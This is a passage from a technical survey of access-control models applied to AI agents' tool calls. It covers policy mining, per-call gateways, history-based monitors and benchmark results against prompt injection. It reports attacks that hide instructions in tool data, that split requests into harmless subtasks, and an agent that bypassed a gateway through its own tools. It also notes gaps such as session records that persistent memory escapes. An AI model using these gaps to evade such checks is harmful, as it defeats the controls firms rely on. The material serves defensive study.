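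### Listing every combination of conditions

A policy that lists its permitted minterms one by one can have up to 2ⁿ rules for n conditions, or 1,024 for ten. Policies often need far fewer. For example, the single rule "Permit if a manager has signed off" covers 512 of the 1,024 minterms. No policy on ten conditions needs more than 512 rules, because one rule can cover two permitted minterms that differ only in the last condition.

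Some policies do need all 512 rules, such as one that permits a request when an odd number of the ten conditions are true. A rule that left out a condition would apply whether that condition was true or false, so it would also permit some requests with an even number. Every rule must therefore mention all ten conditions and can cover only one minterm. A Datalog program with layered negation can instead go through the conditions one at a time and record whether the count so far is odd or even. That takes about four rules per condition, or about 40 in total, so the gap grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

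Few firms would want this policy. The earlier example, in which 1,024 permit rules replace ten deny rules with two conditions each, is more realistic. That is also the proven minimum, because there are 1,024 ways to make exactly one condition in each pair true, and each requires a different permit rule.

### Finding a small set of roles

Even if a small policy exists, it can be hard to find. Policy mining is the automatic search for a policy that reproduces existing permissions. In role mining, the input is a list of who has which permission, and the usual aim is to cover the list with as few roles as possible. This problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a number of roles within a factor of n^0.9 of the minimum, where n is the size of the input.

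Many real inputs are easier. Tripunitara's program first removes user-permission pairs that can share a role with another pair. It then lists all the blocks that cannot grow, and a solver picks the smallest set of them that covers every pair. This method found the minimum for all the older benchmarks and for 22 of 37 newer ones. One older benchmark needs 398 roles to cover 185,294 user-permission pairs, while another needs 565 roles for only 5,552 pairs. The savings therefore depend heavily on how regular the permissions are.

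A mining algorithm can also produce more roles than a policy needs. For one of the harder inputs, an earlier method found 99 roles in under a second, while Tripunitara's found 30 in just under two hours. A firm that used the faster method might wrongly attribute the extra roles to RBAC itself.

### Finding short rules

*Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (Xu and Stoller, 2013) presented the first algorithm for mining attribute rules. It measures a policy's size by weighted structural complexity, which counts the attribute values, operations and comparisons in all the rules, with adjustable weights. If every weight is 1, the rule about department, region and project scores 4, for three comparisons and one operation. The version with constants has 1,000 rules that score 7 each, or 7,000 in total.

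Finding the policy with the lowest score is NP-hard. To prove this, Xu and Stoller consider users and resources whose only attributes are their identities. Each rule then works like a role, so a fast method for mining rules would also solve a hard role-mining problem.

Their algorithm starts with a rule for one existing permission and tries to generalize it by replacing fixed values with comparisons. It then merges and simplifies the rules. In their university example, the same ten rules produce 168 permissions for 22 users and 24,077 for 920 users. The algorithm recovered these rules almost exactly. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) reports scores below 100 for all its mined policies, while policies that repeat the log score thousands of times higher.

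For relationship rules, the score also counts the length of each path. In one test, the algorithms in *Greedy and Evolutionary Algorithms for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies* had to recover 39 rules from 2,687 permissions in a document-processing service. On the two largest test policies, one algorithm's rules were on average 84% similar to the originals, and the other's were 91% similar. The policy language cannot express a step repeated any number of times, so these algorithms could not find the recursive rule for P3. A later paper, *Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values* (2020), uses the same measure of size when some attribute values are unknown.

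Most of these tests start from a known set of rules, generate permissions from it and check whether the algorithm can recover the rules. They show that mining can find a compact policy where one exists, but they give little evidence of how often real permissions have one. *ABAC Lab* (2025) describes a data set in which users with identical attributes have different permissions. Attribute rules can reproduce those permissions only if they name individual users.

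### Language models as rule writers

A short policy is useful only if it also makes the right access decisions. In *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, More and Sural (2025) asked Gemini and ChatGPT models to infer rules directly from access data. Their larger tests used Gemini models and data generated from 20 rules. Given a table of 4,000 user-resource pairs, one model produced about 112 rules, and 99% of the accesses these rules granted were correct. Given 1,500 pairs, another model produced about two rules, and only 24% of the accesses they granted were correct.

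*Generation, Not Selection* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) describes a newer method in which the language model, Claude Opus 5, only proposes rules. A program discards any rule that would allow a request the log shows as denied, and a greedy algorithm then repeatedly picks a rule that covers many of the remaining permitted requests. If the proposals include all the rules of an optimal policy with s rules, and the log has m permitted requests, the resulting policy has at most s(1 + ln m) rules. For nine optimal rules and 1,600 permitted requests, the limit is 75 rules.

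The actual results were much better. Kumar and colleagues compared a conventional rule generator with a combination of that generator and the language model:

| Synthetic data | Optimal rules | Conventional generator | With language model | Wrongly allowed new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General IT | 9 | 14.6 | 9.6 | fell from 4.8% to 1.3% |
| Financial services | 9 | 11.2 | 9.2 | fell from 1.3% to 0.2% |

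These are averages over five logs for each domain. The model helped most with rare rules, because it could produce a sensible rule from the attribute names when the log contained few examples. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names in one IT log with meaningless codes, the share of optimal rules that the model recovered fell from 100% to 33%. Their rules compare attributes only with constants, so the method would still need 1,000 rules for the policy about departments, regions and projects.

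### Does anyone need to read the policy?

Xu and Stoller cite usability studies which found that concise policies are easier to manage. Short rules can also expose mistakes. If Ana changes jobs and keeps an old permission, the permission looks like any other entry in a list of 24,077. But a mining algorithm will probably need a rule just for that permission, and Xu and Stoller's program can flag such rules for review.

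But the shortest policy is not always the safest. In the university example, the algorithm replaced the condition "type = transcript" in one rule with a comparison of departments. This left existing permissions unchanged, but a rule that no longer checks the type might give access to a new kind of record later. Xu and Stoller therefore let administrators mark attributes that the algorithm must keep. A more succinct language also carries a risk because, as Masoumzadeh and colleagues point out, extra features complicate policies and make misconfiguration more likely.

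The firm could keep the single ABAC rule as its source and have a program generate the 1,000 roles, much as a compiler produces machine code. Reviewers would then need to read only the rule, not the roles. This works as long as the program is correct and nobody edits the roles by hand.

People can also review a summary of the policy. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the algorithm behind Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer, which turns a policy into a minimal set of findings that together cover all the access it allows. Users archive the findings that describe intended access and edit the policy to remove any other access. The number of findings then matters more to reviewers than the length of the policy, but they still have to know which access the firm intended.

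These methods reduce reading, but the system still has to update the larger policy or its data. In a hospital policy that Bui, Stoller and Li adapted, the relationship version stores a patient's treating team once. The attribute version copies the team into every item of the patient's record, so the system has to update every item when the team changes.

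## Which differences matter when a single tool call is checked?

When Ana's agent emits a call to send_file, the software that runs the agent can hold the call until a separate component has decided whether it may go ahead. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes an open specification for this step, the Open Agent Passport. The decision point receives the tool's name and arguments, along with a signed "passport" that lists the agent's permitted actions and limits. It then works through a fixed sequence:

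1. Refuse if the passport is not active or does not cover this action.
2. Refuse if there are no rules for this action, or if the passport's holder has not passed the identity checks that the rules require.
3. Refuse if any rule's condition is true, such as "amount > limit per transaction".
4. Refer the call to a person if the passport demands it, and otherwise allow it.

The language model takes no part in this, so text that talks the model into making a call does not change the answer. (The referral to a person is in the specification, but the reference software does not yet implement it.)

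A policy can distinguish two tool calls only if its inputs differ between them. The passport describes the agent but not the person whose message prompted it to act. Surapani and colleagues want the decision point to also receive the whole chain of principals, the scope they delegated, the time and session, and a record of where the content that led to the call came from.

### The weakest construct for each feature

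| Feature of the call | Example | Weakest construct that handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tool matters | analysts may call send_file | a role |
| Numbers and free-form text | a payment of at most $5,000; an address at an approved domain | attribute comparisons and text patterns |
| An argument names a resource | document 17 belongs to Ana's team | a relationship between user and object |
| Folders or sub-agents of unknown depth | P3; an agent that hires another agent | recursion, or a stored closure |
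| An exception takes access away | no sending while a document is under embargo | negation or a deny rule |
| The resource is new | a first payment to a supplier | an unbounded domain, with a rule about properties |

The third row is easy to overlook because "document 17" reaches the decision point as a piece of text like any other. That text doesn't include the document's folder, owner or label, so something has to look them up before the call can be decided. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy language whose rules can compare a tool's arguments with fixed values, test them against patterns and lists, and measure the length of an array. The language has no operation for looking up facts about the thing an argument names, so P3 would have to be rewritten as a list of document numbers.

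The word "unless" does not always call for negation. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a rule for finance managers. They may pay invoices only in business hours, and each invoice must be approved unless the manager is on the corporate network. Two permit rules are enough:

```
correct:  permit if hours ∧ approved      permit if hours ∧ network
wrong:    permit if hours ∧ approved      permit if network
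```

The wrong version also lets a manager on the corporate network pay at night, though it looks natural. Unlike this exception, which restores access, an embargo removes it and so requires negation, a deny rule or a stored "not under embargo" fact.

New resources are a problem for any policy that relies on a list. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested an authorization gateway on simulated banking tasks with an allowlist of known payees, and the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. A language with an unbounded domain can accept unlisted payees, but someone still has to specify what makes a new payee acceptable. For example, a rule could require the payee to be on an invoice that a manager has approved, provided that the decision point has access to the invoices.

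### One permission for every possible call

Roles can reproduce any of these decisions at a given moment if the administrator treats each combination of tool and arguments as a separate permission. For send_file, one permission would be "send document 17 to the partner's domain". With 10,000 documents and 50 approved domains, there would be 500,000 permissions, and a program could generate a table of that size.

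Amounts of money require even more table entries. A limit of $5,000 covers 500,000 different amounts in whole cents for each payee, while a single comparison with the limit replaces all of them. The method fails completely in two cases. Free-form text has no finite list of values, so the table can't cover a policy that depends on the wording of a message. Role tables also can't check the time, so a rule about office hours needs an outside program to switch roles on and off.

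A developer can avoid most of this by sorting calls into classes first, for example by offering "pay_small" and "pay_large" as separate tools. This is a good design for a handful of classes. The code that sorts the calls does the attribute comparison, so the roles themselves do not become more expressive.

Many deployed systems check only the tool's name. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary scope in OAuth, the usual standard for delegating access between applications, might be "email.send", which specifies neither the recipient nor the content. Shi and colleagues compared their system, Progent, with a defence of this kind, in which a language model picks the tools for a task in advance and removes the rest. That defence completed fewer tasks and stopped fewer attacks than Progent, because it had to either remove a tool entirely or allow it with any arguments.

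### Agents that delegate to other agents

Sub-agents are the most distinctively "agentic" row of the table, and the existing theory handles them well. Ibrahim and Li add three types to an ordinary OpenFGA schema: agents, sessions and scopes. A user delegates to an agent by adding an edge, and that agent can delegate to another in the same way. For viewing a folder, the resulting rule amounts to this:

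```
delegated  =  agents reachable through delegation edges from someone who may view the folder
in_scope   =  agents with an active session in the folder's scope or a scope above it
can_view   =  human viewers  or  (delegated and in_scope)
```

The first line needs recursion because nobody knows in advance how many agents will be in the chain. If the firm allows at most K delegations, a schema with one relation for each level expresses the same rule without recursion.

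Ibrahim and Li define the addition as an operator that takes an existing schema and returns an extended one. They prove that it leaves people's access unchanged, because the new branch of the rule contains only agents and the old schema had none. They also prove that whenever an agent has a permission, some person holds that permission, an unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from that person to the agent, and a session is active in a suitable scope. Removing the last such chain therefore removes the agent's access.

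The "some person" in the theorem need not be the person the agent is working for. Suppose Ana and Ben both delegate to the same planning agent, and only Ana may view Clients. If the agent has a session in the right scope, a check on the agent alone allows it to view Clients while working for Ben. The theorem still holds because Ana may view Clients, but the agent has used her authority for Ben's task. The firm can prevent this by giving each user a separate agent identity, or by having the enforcement point check Ben's permissions as well.

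The printed schema also uses the same kind of delegation edge for every permission, so an agent that Ana employs only to read would also inherit her right to edit, unless a condition or a separate scope prevents it.

Adding agent types slows a typical check modestly. Ibrahim and Li generated data for one application like Google Drive and one like Slack, with up to about 786,000 stored relationships, and timed checks with and without the agent types. In the largest Drive case, the median check rose from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds, but the mean more than doubled, so a minority of checks became much slower. One-fifth of the operations in the version with agent types were writes, while the baseline had none, which biases the comparison somewhat against the agent types. The test chains had at most two further delegations after the first, so the timings are little evidence of how longer chains would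 perform.

### Are the three models insufficient for agents?

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that none of the three models is enough when agents delegate work and combine results. The argument bundles together several kinds of shortcoming, which call for different remedies:

| Tallam's claim | Kind of limit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| RBAC does not model relationships between resources | size and update work | roles can list the outcomes, but someone must revise the list when a folder moves |
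| RBAC cannot tie an agent's access to one user and one workflow | size, or missing input | one role per combination works if the request identifies both |
| ABAC does not model the chain of accesses | missing data | the protection state has no record of earlier calls |
| ReBAC schemas do not treat agents as principals | none | a designer can add an agent type |
| ReBAC treats delegation as static | update work | the application can write an edge for each task and give it an expiry time |
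| ReBAC cannot constrain a set of accesses together | missing data | this too depends on earlier calls |

Only a few of the limits are about expressive power. RBAC rules cannot depend on the time of day. Attribute rules without recursion cannot follow a delegation chain of unlimited length, but they can test every member if the request includes the chain as a list. Zanzibar-style rewrites cannot count, so Ibrahim and Li leave "three of five managers must approve" to a trusted program outside the schema. Tallam's strongest points concern combined results and permissions that change during a task, which no check of one isolated call can settle.

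Missing input is the most serious of these limits for a single call, because no policy language can make up for it. If a request from the owner and a request from an impostor look identical to the decision point, every policy returns the same decision for both. Kodathala's experiment used nine cases from a red-teaming study of live agents. A policy that saw only the tool and its arguments blocked four. In the other five, the attacker posed as someone else and used a tool that the owner legitimately needs. When the policy also saw the sender's verified identity, it blocked all nine.

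Kodathala's gateway supplies that identity by having each user's software sign every message with a secret key and requiring each tool call to cite the latest verified message in the session. The comparison used Kodathala's own reimplementation of the weaker policy, so it is best read as a test of one missing component. Identity doesn't help when Ana herself asks the agent to read a poisoned document, because the resulting call does carry her authority. In that case, only rules about the call's arguments and resources can stop it.

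### What tests of per-call checks measure

AgentDojo and ASB are benchmarks in which agents carry out everyday tasks while attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| System and test | Attack success without it | With it | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | about the same |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | about the same |
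| Open Agent Passport, public contest | 74.6% (permissive policy) | 0% (strict policy) | not measured |
| aiAuthZ, AgentDojo banking tasks | 0% | 0% | completed tasks fell from 100% to 80% |

Progent works well with a simple policy language because a language model writes a new policy for each task, based on the user's request, and fills in concrete values such as "recipient = alice". A policy that covers one user and one task doesn't have to compare the user's clearance with a document's label. The first policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

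Later updates are riskier because they draw on data that an attacker may have planted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* makes this objection and adds that Progent's guarantees are limited by the quality of its policies.

The current version of Progent addresses the first point in that 2026 paper with a solver that checks whether an updated policy allows any call the old one blocked. If so, the update needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect at once. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved all such updates automatically to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% does not depend on careful reviewers.

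The contest result is much weaker evidence than it looks. Participants tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers, and none of the 879 attempts at the hardest level succeeded. But Uchibeke describes that level's policy as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", and a policy that refuses every transfer will block every unauthorized one. According to another passage, the policy did allow transfers to approved recipients. Either way, the contest did not measure whether honest customers could still make payments. Participants also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke founded the company that runs the system.

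In the aiAuthZ test, both language models resisted the attacks without the gateway, so it had nothing to improve. It still blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it also refused the first-time payment. Each condition had only 20 pairs of task and attack, so the percentages are rough.

Speed matters little in choosing between the approaches, because even the slower check usually takes less time than the tool it guards. Kodathala's local rules took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Uchibeke's cloud service took a median of 53 milliseconds, about 15 of them to evaluate the policy and the rest for lookups, signatures and network handling. Uchibeke estimates that the tools themselves usually take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds.

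### Can language models write the policies?

They write valid policies far more often than correct ones. Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 written requirements, each with a schema, and asked for a Cedar policy in one attempt. A solver then checked whether the policy allowed what the requirement demanded and stayed within its bounds:

| Model | Valid Cedar | Correct policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
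| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training on such tasks | 99.2% | 46.9% |

Although the small model was trained on data from the same templates as the test, more than half of its policies were wrong. A syntax check would have passed nearly all of them, which is a good argument for using a language that a solver can analyse.

Feedback from the solver helps a great deal. In *AutoCedar*, one model working alone produced a policy equivalent to the reference version in 132 of 200 cases. The same model, with reviewed requirements and counterexamples to learn from, managed 178. Three runs did not finish, and the other 19 policies satisfied their generated requirements perfectly. The requirements were wrong. (The two studies used different test cases and standards of correctness, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.)

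A generated policy can also be too strict to use. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes a test of Cedar rules on recorded runs of medical agents. A model had derived the rules mostly from an 88-rule safety policy. They blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary-task runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing. Live agents might learn to do this, but the actions in a recorded run are fixed. The test was also designed to measure how much of the policy the rules covered, not whether agents could still do their work.

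The hardest mistakes to catch are in the schema. *AutoCedar* includes the example of a musician who lets members of her band download an unreleased album. A model might give each user a text attribute called "role" and test whether it equals "band member". That policy is valid, but it lets members of every band download the album. The correct rule follows a relationship from the track to its album, then to the band and its members. If the schema contains only the role, the solver cannot represent the difference, so a reviewer has to notice that the relationship is missing before anyone writes the policy.

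## Can these models limit a sequence of tool calls?

P4 forbids Ana's agent to send anything outside after it has read a confidential file. No policy language can express this rule if the protection state stays the same when the agent reads. Suppose the firm has a public price list and a confidential bid:

```
history 1:  the agent reads the price list   →  state γ
history 2:  the agent reads the bid          →  state γ
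request:    send document 17 to the partner firm
answer:     decide(request, γ), after either history
```

P4 requires "yes" after the first history and "no" after the second. If the request and the state are the same after both, a policy that decides from them alone must give the same answer, whether it uses roles, attributes, relationships or Datalog. Reading the bid must therefore change the state. The request could instead carry a log of earlier calls, but then some other component has to keep the log. For P4, one recorded bit per session is enough.

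### Four ways to keep the record

**An attribute that changes on use.** In the usage control model UCON, which Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, introduced, an access can itself change attributes. P4 becomes:

```
before a read:  if sensitivity(o) = confidential, set exposed(s) = true
outside send:   allowed only if exposed(s) = false
```

UCON also permits updates during or after an access, but updating the flag after the read would be too late here, because an agent that runs two calls at once could send the bid before the flag changes. Attributes that change can also limit how many times an action is allowed. *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control*, by Park, Zhang and Sandhu, gives the example of iTunes, which originally let a user burn the same playlist to CD ten times. Each burn lowers a stored count by one, and the rule allows a burn only if the count is at least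 one.

The enforcement point adds a "has_read" edge to the relationship graph from the session to each file the agent reads. The policy blocks the agent from sending anything outside if any of these files is confidential. These edges take more storage than one bit, but they also cover a file that someone reclassifies as confidential after the agent has read it.

In NGAC, the read can trigger an obligation that creates a prohibition on the agent's process. The change is then part of the policy, whereas in most relationship-based systems the application has to write the edge to the relationship graph.

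**A label that rises.** The session starts with the lowest security label, and each read raises it to the least label that dominates both the session's and the file's. The usual write rule of mandatory control then applies. If the partner's domain has the label "internal":

| Step | Session's label afterwards | May the agent send to the partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts | public | yes |
| Agent reads document 17 | internal | yes |
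| Agent reads the bid | confidential | no |

This handles all levels with one rule. Like P4 itself, the rule is too broad, since after reading the bid, the agent can't send the partner even the public price list.

### The Chinese Wall

History-based rules are much older than AI agents. In 1989, Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalized a rule for market analysts, who must not advise a company if they have inside information about its competitor. Files belong to companies, and competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may start anywhere. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst can still open Bank A's but no longer Oil Company B's. The system keeps a table of who has opened what and applies this rule:

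```
may_read(u, o)  iff  u has already opened a file of company(o),
                     or u has opened no file in conflict_class(o)
```

Brewer and Nash argue that fixed security labels cannot reproduce the Chinese Wall policy. With three classes of three companies, an administrator could define 27 clearances, one for each combination of one company per class, and give each analyst one of them. That prevents an analyst from accessing two competitors' files but removes the analyst's free choice of company. And if a colleague falls ill and management wants to reassign an analyst, the labels don't record which files the analyst has already opened. Attributes that can change solve this problem. Park and colleagues express the policy in UCON with two attributes that record the companies and classes a person has accessed.

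The policy also needs a rule for writing. Otherwise an analyst could copy Oil Company A's secrets into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works for Oil Company B might read them. Brewer and Nash's rule prevents an analyst who has opened confidential files from two companies from writing to either company's files.

They also warn against keeping a separate history for each combination of user and process, because a user could then open both competitors' files through different programs. The same problem arises if the firm keeps P4's record per session and the agent has a memory that outlasts the session. The agent could read the bid today, save a summary and send it tomorrow in a new session, whose record wouldn't show that the agent had read the bid.

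### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asks which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees each step of a program and can only stop the program before a forbidden one. The article describes such monitors as security automata. Its first example bans sending messages after reading a file, which is nearly P4. The automaton for P4 has two states:

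```
clean    --reads a confidential file-->          exposed
clean    --any other step-->                     clean
exposed  --any step except an outside send-->    exposed
```

The "exposed" state has no arrow for an outside send, so the monitor stops the agent if it tries one. Schneider also writes Lampson's access matrix as the state of a security automaton. In these terms, the four ways of keeping the record are different ways of storing an automaton's state.

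Schneider proves that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

1. It judges each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has violated it, no later step can repair the violation.
3. Every violation is detectable after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, though "safety" has a different meaning here than in "safety analysis". P4 and a limit on the number of calls are both safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012) classify history-based access control policies in general as safety properties.

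The policy "Every customer who pays eventually gets a receipt" fails the third condition, because the agent could always send the receipt later. A monitor can block every other action after the payment, but it can't make the agent send the receipt. The policy becomes enforceable if the receipt is due within ten steps, but not if it is due within ten seconds, because time keeps passing even when the monitor stops the agent.

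Policies about information flow fail the first condition. Suppose the agent reads the bid and then books a flight to Oslo if the bid is high, or to Rome if it is low. Either booking looks harmless, and it leaks information only because the agent would have booked differently had the bid been different. A monitor that sees only one run can't detect the leak. It can ban all outside bookings after the agent reads the bid, but that also stops bookings that don't depend on the bid. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent information flow always enforce a stricter policy like this one.

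Other monitors can do more than stop a program. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes edit automata, which can also replace, suppress and insert actions, and so can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, a gateway could send the receipt itself. In practice, a monitor may have less control than Schneider assumes. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) discusses a model in which the monitor can observe some actions but not prevent them, such as the automatic renewal of a subscription.

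### Rules about the order of calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which keeps a trace of all tool calls and their results. Its rules can require one call before or after another and can compare their arguments. For instance, a shop's agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer who owns that order. In simplified notation, P4 would be:

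```
not Seq( read_file(f),     true,
         send_file(d, r),  label(f) = confidential and outside(r) )
```

Before each call, Agent-C uses a solver to check whether the trace could still satisfy the rules with the call added. If it couldn't, the model must generate a different call. Rules that require a later action are subject to Schneider's limit. Agent-C guarantees that a run that ends normally has satisfied these rules, but a run can also end in an error.

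Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service, where the policy documents were part of the benchmark. Each cell gives the result without and then with Agent-C:

| Model and setting | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
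| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because Agent-C enforces the same rules that the test measures, and an attack counts as harmful only if the agent breaks one of them. The column on completed tasks is more informative, and it suggests that enforcing these rules didn't stop the agents from doing their work. However, with a smaller open model, ordinary tasks took 44% longer than without any guardrail.

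### Forbidden combinations and budgets

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses a simpler record of the types of action that have occurred in a session, along with a list of pairs of types that must not occur together. When one agent delegates to another, the second gets no permissions that the first lacks, and it is bound by all of the first agent's forbidden pairs and possibly more. Budgets limit quantities such as delegation depth, the number of irreversible effects and the cost of computing.

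For P4, the firm would forbid the pair "read confidential" and "send outside". This is stricter than P4 because the pair has no order, so an agent that has already sent a file outside could no longer read a confidential one. Muruaga's software also supports ordered sequences, which avoid this problem.

Muruaga tested the system without relying on the model to resist, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the domain, to 0%. But task completion also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Some loss is expected with rules this coarse, because many honest tasks also involve reading something and then sending a message. Forbidding pairs of calls also can't stop attacks that need only one call. For these, Muruaga checks that each call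 fits the task declared at the start, which cut the success rate of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

A budget can also limit the damage when someone's permission ends during a task. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin of access tokens that remain valid for a fixed time. If a token lasts 60 seconds after the firm revokes Ana's access, an agent that makes ten calls a second can make 600 unauthorized calls. If the agent instead has to renew the token every 20 calls, it can make at most 20 unauthorized calls, however fast it works.

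### Changing the policy or labelling the data

Progent stores some of the history in its policy, which a language model rewrites as the agent works. In one example by Shi and colleagues, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the next version of the policy allows Slack messages only to that name. The solver ensures that the policy can't become more permissive without approval, but it doesn't force the policy to become stricter. If the language model doesn't remove the permission to send after the agent reads the bid, P4 fails.

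In CaMeL, one language model writes a program that sets out the tool calls, and a second, quarantined model processes untrusted data but can't influence the program's control flow (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). An instruction hidden in a document therefore can't add a new call. On AgentDojo, CaMeL was substantially more secure than filtering the available tools or marking untrusted text in the prompt, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

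A written program also makes finer rules possible, because software can track which values each call uses. If the program reads the bid but sends only the price list, P4 would block the send, but a rule on data flow could allow it. The software must also follow the program's branches, or it would miss the flights to Oslo and Rome. Schneider's monitors can't do this kind of analysis, because they observe only the steps of the current run.

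### Allowed accesses that add up to a forbidden result

Tallam is concerned that an agent may be allowed to read each of several sources even though the person it works for should not learn what the sources reveal together. The 2026 paper cites a study in which agents with web search identified people from anonymized interviews, although each search looked harmless. In another study, an attack split a legitimate request into subtasks that were harmless individually but together violated the security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

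If the firm knows which combinations are dangerous, it can forbid them, as the Chinese Wall does. The record then has to follow the data from agent to agent, because one agent may read the bid, another may summarize it and a third may send the summary. Tallam points to PCAS, a system that records which calls, results and messages depend on one another and enforces rules derived from Datalog. Recursion is useful here:

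```
exposed(X) :- read_confidential(X).
exposed(X) :- depends_on(X, Y), exposed(Y).
```

With PCAS, compliance with policies rose from 48% to 93%.

But nobody can list every dangerous combination in advance, because whether two documents reveal a secret depends on their content, on what the reader already knows and on what the language model infers from them. Tallam therefore calls the general problem unsolved, and the argument for this is convincing. It is weaker as an objection to relationship- or attribute-based control in particular, because a better policy language would not supply the missing knowledge either.

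### What the record costs

P4 allows a send when there is no record of a confidential read, so it also allows a send after a confidential read that the log missed. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that the monitor must cover them all. The monitor must also cover every way to read. When Kodathala tested an authorization gateway with two agent programs whose own file and web tools were still switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway.

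The system also has to record calls in a definite order. If a read and a send arrive together and the system checks both before recording either, it may allow both. Muruaga's guarantee therefore assumes that the system admits calls one at a time. This is feasible for a single store. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 trials in which 32 processes tried to use the same single-use permission at once, and exactly one succeeded each time. Keeping one order across several servers is harder.

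Recorded history also makes access harder to predict. An agent can send document 17 and then read the bid, but if it reads the bid first, it can no longer send the document. Whether Ana's agent can send document 17 therefore depends on what the agent has already done. Park and Sandhu observe that predicting access in such a system is closer to safety analysis than to looking up an entry in a table.

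Some of the analysis is still possible if the firm passes the record to the policy as an ordinary attribute. Cedar's solver could prove that no policy allows the agent to send anything outside the firm when "exposed" is true, but not that "exposed" is true whenever the agent has read a confidential file, because the code that sets the attribute is outside the policy.
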